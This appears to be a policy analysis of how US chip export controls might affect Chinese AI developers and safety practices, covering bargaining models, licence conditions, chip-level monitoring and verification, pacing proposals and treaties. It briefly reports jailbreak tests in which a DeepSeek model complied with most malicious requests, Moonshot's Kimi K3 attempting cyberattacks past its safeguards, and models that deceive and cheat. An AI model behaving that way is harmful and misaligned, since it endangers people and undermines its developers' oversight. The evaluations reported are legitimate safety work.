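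Releasing a model's weights openly reduces the number of chips Chinese developers need to serve users. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that anyone with sufficient hardware can run an open-weight model privately. A Chinese developer can therefore win users abroad without supplying the chips that serve them, and save its own chips for training, though it gives up some of the revenue that would pay for more chips. Training the next model still takes a large number of chips under the developer's own control.

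### Data that would show a change

Market shares would be far more useful if they measured computing power and named the models sold. Epoch AI publishes databases of chip sales and ownership, but according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the Chinese totals leave out smuggled and rented chips. If the new rule pushed developers from rented Nvidia chips to Huawei's, these totals would rise even if the developers ended up with less computing power. An estimate of dependence has to cover every source of chips, including smuggling and rental.

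The chips that developers use for their most demanding work would be a better measure of dependence than the number of chips they buy. Dependence would clearly be falling if several leading Chinese companies trained their best models on Chinese chips, then chose those chips again for the next model. It would be rising if they used Chinese chips to serve customers but sought out Nvidia's for training. A shrinking premium on smuggled chips would suggest that Chinese chips were improving, unless smuggling had become easier. Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory would be an earlier indicator, because it limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish.

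Moonshot's releases offer a test of the November rule. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release its next major model in about January 2027, but that model would show little because Moonshot could have trained it on chips it rented before the February deadline. The following model would be due in July 2027. If it arrives on time and performs well, and Moonshot has not found another supply of Nvidia chips, the company depends on those chips less than its own reported forecast implies.

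## Can access to chips change how foreign developers handle safety?

Moonshot reportedly expects to need twice as long between releases if it loses access to overseas computing power, so it would presumably make concessions to keep that access. A supplier could ask it, for example, to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. The US government has not published any chip licence that requires a foreign developer to do this. The conditions it has announced concern money, theft, diverted chips and ties with China.

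Control over chips could affect safety in four ways. A licence can require safety or security practices from the buyer. A chip can have features that let an outsider check how the buyer uses it. A shortage of chips abroad can give the controlling country's own developers a longer lead, and so more time for safety work. Finally, governments can trade access to chips for commitments in an international agreement. (Safety here means keeping a model from causing serious harm, whether someone misuses it or it acts against its developer's intentions. Security means keeping chips and models away from thieves and unauthorised users.)

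### How much a developer would accept

Suppose again that access to foreign chips is worth 100 to a developer and its fallback is worth 40. The developer gains by accepting any condition that reduces the value of access by less than 60. If better Chinese chips raise the value of the fallback to 85, the developer will accept a reduction of at most 15.

These limits assume that the developer fully believes the supplier. Let p be the chance, in the developer's view, that the supplier would cut it off for refusing, and q the chance that supplies would continue if it accepted. Write V for the value of access and V₀ for the value of the fallback. Accepting is then worth qV + (1 − q)V₀ minus the cost of the condition, and refusing is worth (1 − p)V + pV₀. The developer accepts if

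cost ≤ (p + q − 1) × (V − V₀)

| Chance of a cut-off after refusing | Chance of supply after accepting | Highest acceptable cost, fallback 40 | Highest acceptable cost, fallback 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60 | 15 |
| 80% | 80% | 36 | 9 |
| 100% | 50% | 30 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer expects the same supplies whatever it does, so access to chips gives it no reason to change how it handles safety. Chinese buyers have some grounds to doubt that their behavior affects supply, since Washington stopped and then resumed H20 sales in 2025 although the buyers had not changed what they did.

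A developer can also accept a condition and then ignore it. If the gap is 60 and the developer expects a one-in-ten chance that inspectors will catch a breach and its access will be cut off, it loses only 6 on average by cheating. It will then obey only conditions whose burden is less than 6. American encryption companies did something similar in the 1990s, when they promised key recovery in return for export permission and mostly failed to deliver it.

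Some safety conditions would burden a developer much more than others. Testing a finished model for hacking skills probably costs a small fraction of what it took to train, while a delay of several months could make a developer lose its place among the leaders. A controller with far too little leverage to slow a developer down may therefore still have enough to make it test. But letting foreigners examine a model can expose commercial secrets, which gives the developer more reason to resist. The developer's government may also refuse the offer on its behalf, as Beijing did with the H200.

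### Licences with conditions

Licence conditions can improve safety only if officials know which practice to require, can check that developers follow it, and would stop supplying chips if they didn't. The United States has attached demanding conditions to chip exports before, but for purposes other than safety.

The closest thing to a success is the case of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials feared that it would pass technology to China. In late 2023 G42 said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and it then sold its holdings in Chinese companies. It made both changes to keep access to American technology. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

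The reward came slowly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted. In November 2025, 19 months after the Microsoft deal, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A company considering a similar concession today might see prompt supply as far from certain.

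The conditions were meant to protect American technology and the American lead. That July, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommended more work with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop either country overtaking the United States in computing power. The assurances on responsible AI came closer to addressing safety, but neither company announced a test that G42's models would have to pass.

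The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have spread security conditions much more widely. It covered the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced models' weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies in most of the world could have avoided the national caps on chips by getting special approval for their data centres, which would have required them to meet American standards for cybersecurity and physical protection, among other requirements. An American cloud company with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

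Protecting weights has some value for safety, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. But a company could have met all these standards while training a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before any company had to comply.

In December 2025, the US administration approved exports of the H200 chip to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, according to Gupta and Reddie (2026) in *The LLM Mirage*. The criteria that followed in January 2026 require testing of the chip itself, with a laboratory confirming its performance before it is shipped to China.

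No chip licence is known to have required safety testing. US law keeps individual licences confidential, so an unpublished licence might contain such a condition, but a secret condition could hardly set an example for other developers.

Gupta and Reddie argue that the gap exists because Washington never defined the harm that its chip controls were supposed to prevent, and used limits on computing power instead. In their view, officials could then renegotiate those limits to serve industry and diplomatic interests. The H200 sale fits this explanation well. A safety condition would need much more detail, including which abilities to test, who runs the tests and what happens if a model fails.

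### What Chinese developers already do

Chinese developers do some safety work that no chip supplier requires. Since August 2023 they have had to assess generative AI services and register them with the authorities before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for models to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions they should not answer. Much of this testing concerns political and other forbidden content, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone break into a power company.

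In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered safety teams and tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had signed an international set of commitments in Seoul that May. Neither document sets penalties for companies that break their commitments.

Outside tests suggest that the safeguards are weak. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center has an interest in making American models look good, but the difference is very large. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that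 its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot warned in its release notes that K3 might make unexpected decisions when instructions were unclear, and advised customers to set explicit limits on what it could do.

The K3 assessment shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a model without leverage over its developer, but can't make the developer act on what they find. The testers needed no licence condition to get access, because Moonshot offered the model to anyone. They published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The testers could not make Moonshot delay the release or strengthen the safeguards first. A licence condition requiring tests before release would have mattered most during those four days.

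Domestic law seems to be the main influence on what Chinese developers do, and it explains why they put so much effort into content. Foreign customers and the companies' own reputations probably matter too. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect that Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would do more for safety than a licence condition, because the developers themselves would then want the tests.

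A chip shortage could also make safety practices worse. Thorough testing takes computing power that a developer could use for training or for serving paying customers, and a company with too little may cut the tests first. No good data exists on how Chinese developers divide their chips among these uses, so this remains a guess.

### Chips that show how they are used

A supplier could check a safety promise more easily if the chips recorded what they did. Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI, ranging from methods that already work to ideas without a prototype. The methods an international treaty would need most are among the least developed.

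Some simple monitoring is possible now. Cloud companies can tell from billing records how many chips each customer uses, power meters can reveal a large cluster, and inspectors can visit a data centre. Software that analyses power and network use has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

Checking where a chip is would need only modest engineering. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A slow answer is inconclusive, because ordinary network delay could explain it. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such computers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. These checks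 would help to catch smugglers, but they would not show what a chip's owner is training.

Three other methods come closer to checking safety:

- A meter on the chip counts calculations and stops the chip when it has used up an allowance, which a regulator can renew. This could enforce a limit on the size of a training run.
- The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training and check that they get the same results, which shows whether the developer trained the model in the way it described.
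- A sealed area of the chip runs a program and signs a statement about the result. A developer could use it to prove that it had carried out a particular safety test, without handing over the model.

Ansari judges that all three still need research. Nvidia's H100 already has a sealed area of this kind, but Ansari thinks it is better suited to small checks on a single chip than to certifying a training run on thousands of chips. The H100 also counts its calculations, but the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

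A chip does not have to be impossible to tamper with for these methods to be useful. A government with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protections on one chip, but altering thousands in secret is much harder. Suppose a country has altered 5 percent of its chips and inspectors examine 60 chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This works only if the country has declared all its chips and the tampering leaves a visible trace. Inspectors of nuclear material similarly look for evidence of cheating instead of trying to make it physically impossible.

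No government has yet used such features to enforce a safety rule. Ansari warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated before these features are in wide use. The millions of chips already in use would also lack any feature that needs new hardware.

The political obstacle may be greater than the technical one. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing's suspicion was predictable, since a feature that lets Washington switch off a chip over a safety breach would also let it do so in a trade dispute. Designers have suggested that several governments could share control of such a switch, and that the circuit designs could be public. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody has worked out either in detail.

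Even a perfect meter of chip use would miss some dangers. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap and widely available hardware. A developer can also distil a large private model into a smaller one below any limit. Verification through chips is therefore best suited to the few companies that train the largest models.

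### A lead that gives time for safety work

Controls can also affect safety by slowing foreign developers down, which gives the leading companies room to be more careful. The foreign developers don't have to agree to this, but the lead must be long enough that the leading companies can give up some of it, and they must use that time to work on safety.

In the autumn, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work cannot keep up. He admits that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models could do little on their own and so gave researchers little to study. Current models sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks that even one or two extra years, if developers used them well, could greatly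 reduce the risk of a serious failure.

The plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns this plan into an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. One proposal is that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

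Such waits shorten a lead if foreign rivals keep working. With a hypothetical lead of eight months, American developers could wait 60 days four times, or 90 days twice, before a rival caught up. Chip controls would lengthen the lead. If Moonshot is right that a complete cut-off would add six months to each release, every Chinese release would give American companies time for another two or three waits. This is the strongest argument for keeping the controls strict, and it explains why Amodei wants both a slower pace and no sales of advanced chips to China.

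American companies have benefited from chip controls since 2022 but have only begun to try the rest of the plan. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. Neither limits the pace of development. Leicht and Singer note that the companies have not agreed on what slowing down means. It could mean limiting models' abilities, computing power or the amount of computing power used to build new models. They add that competition law may stop companies from coordinating and that President Trump had shown no interest. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

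Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company currently in the lead should not decide how fast the whole industry develops AI. The objection is reasonable, because Anthropic would gain commercially from a slowdown that preserved its lead. Laws that Congress writes and outside evaluators enforce would partly address it, and the November outline moves toward such laws.

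What American companies do with a lead does little to change what happens inside Chinese companies. Anthropic hopes that other developers will copy good practices because employees and customers reward those practices. That may work among companies in San Francisco that compete for the same staff. Chinese developers hire mostly in China and compete on price with many of their models, so the pressure on them is probably weaker. They can still adopt any safety technique that American researchers publish, without reducing the American lead.

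### Chips in an international agreement

The most ambitious idea is to make access to chips a benefit of joining an agreement on AI safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement loosely modeled on the treaties and inspections that govern nuclear technology. Member countries would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping countries outside the agreement from undercutting these rules.

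Access to chips would give members a reason to keep to the agreement. By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could cut off a member that broke the rules. Each country would write its own laws to meet common standards, and experts from a central organisation and from other members would check the results. At first the group might resemble CoCom, the West's export control body during the Cold War, though CoCom never asked the countries it restricted to join.

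O'Keefe points out that if members receive their share of the benefits as chips and weights outright, one of them could take its share and leave. He also lists benefits that would be easier to withdraw, such as subsidised use of models and reserved computing power for running them. The bargaining example suggests that these would work better, because a member that has to keep renewing its access still has something to lose. But they would also leave members more dependent, and governments that remember what happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026 may want their own machines.

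The plan depends on a technology that China is trying to replace. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined it. If a usable Chinese EUV machine arrives between 2031 and 2039, negotiators have perhaps five to thirteen years, whereas nuclear inspections took decades to develop. They have less time if cheaper methods or large numbers of older chips are good enough.

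No government has tried to exchange AI chips for safety commitments in this way. The closest precedent is the satellite launch agreements with China and Russia, which brought Washington promises on weapons proliferation. The United States and China discussed AI safety in 2026, but apparently not as part of a deal over chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI when they met in May. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

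The US and Chinese leaders went somewhat further in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreeing on minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

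Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). If Washington had wanted to bargain with that computing power, it could have threatened the restriction and offered to drop it. The leaders also discussed tariff cuts and farm purchases, so China may have received something else in return for the language on AI.

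### Whether pressure leaves room for cooperation

A country that has ruled out selling chips cannot offer them in exchange for safety commitments. Amodei's plan has this weakness because, under it, the United States would coordinate with China while maintaining export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry, which called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while trying to widen the American lead.

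Supporters of strict controls could answer that a ban can be lifted, and that older chips or rented computing power would make a useful first offer. This is sound in principle, but it fails if the supplier intends to keep the ban whatever China does. The chance of supply after accepting is then zero, so the formula gives an acceptable cost of zero or less.

They can also answer that China doesn't need access to chips as an incentive to be cautious. If both governments fear losing control of AI, each gains from the other's caution. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear technology for decades and still signed arms control agreements that benefited both. The comparison supports the idea that rivals can cooperate, but it isn't evidence that supplying chips gives a country leverage, since the Soviet Union did not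 need American parts to build its missiles.

Recent events only weakly support the view that pressure destroys cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slower pace as fearmongering in mid-September, yet within two weeks the two leaders had agreed on the incident channel. The Shenzhen understanding came three days after a new restriction. But both arrangements are modest and require little. An agreement with inspections would require far more of China, and resentment over chips could then matter much more.

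Controls can also get in the way of inspections because a developer that trained its model on smuggled chips cannot easily let a foreign inspector into its data centre, where the inspector would see the chips. If officials are right about how Moonshot trained K3, some of the Chinese companies whose models most need checking have the strongest motive to refuse inspections. An agreement could promise not to punish them for chips they already have, but Washington would then be forgiving the evasion that its export rules are meant to stop.

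### Jurisdiction over data centres

Governments can also influence AI developers through the companies that run data centres. Countries claim authority over their own companies' operations abroad, so the US government can regulate how an American firm runs its machines in Malaysia or Spain. The firm could record how much computing power each customer uses, check what customers say about their use, and cut off those that break the rules.

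*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value because American companies tend to run the large ones. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Chinese companies' projects made up 5 percent of the total value, though many projects in China are missing from public sources.

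Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies ran 48 percent of the rest, Washington could claim authority over

54% + (0.48 × 46%) ≈ 76 percent

of the total. The true share is probably lower, because the sample leaves out so much of China's capacity. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, and the researchers could not identify any operator for 36 percent of the value. The figures go up to 2024 and include some projects that companies may never build.

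This kind of authority covers chips already abroad, so it might remain useful after chip controls have weakened. If Chinese companies could make good chips but not enough of them, Chinese developers might still rent chips abroad from Microsoft or Amazon.

Leverage through American data centre operators may not last as long as its supporters hope, because a data centre company is much easier to replace than ASML. A Gulf or Malaysian firm with enough money can buy the chips and hire the engineers, and customers who fear American orders have a reason to prefer it. Host governments may also pass laws forbidding operators to obey those orders. American jurisdiction does not extend to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

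For now, the US government can also influence foreign operators through the licences that the November 2026 rule requires. It could grant a licence on the condition that any Chinese tenant training a very large model lets outside experts test it before release. Some developers might accept, if the Chinese government let them, because testing would burden them much less than losing a third or more of their computing power.
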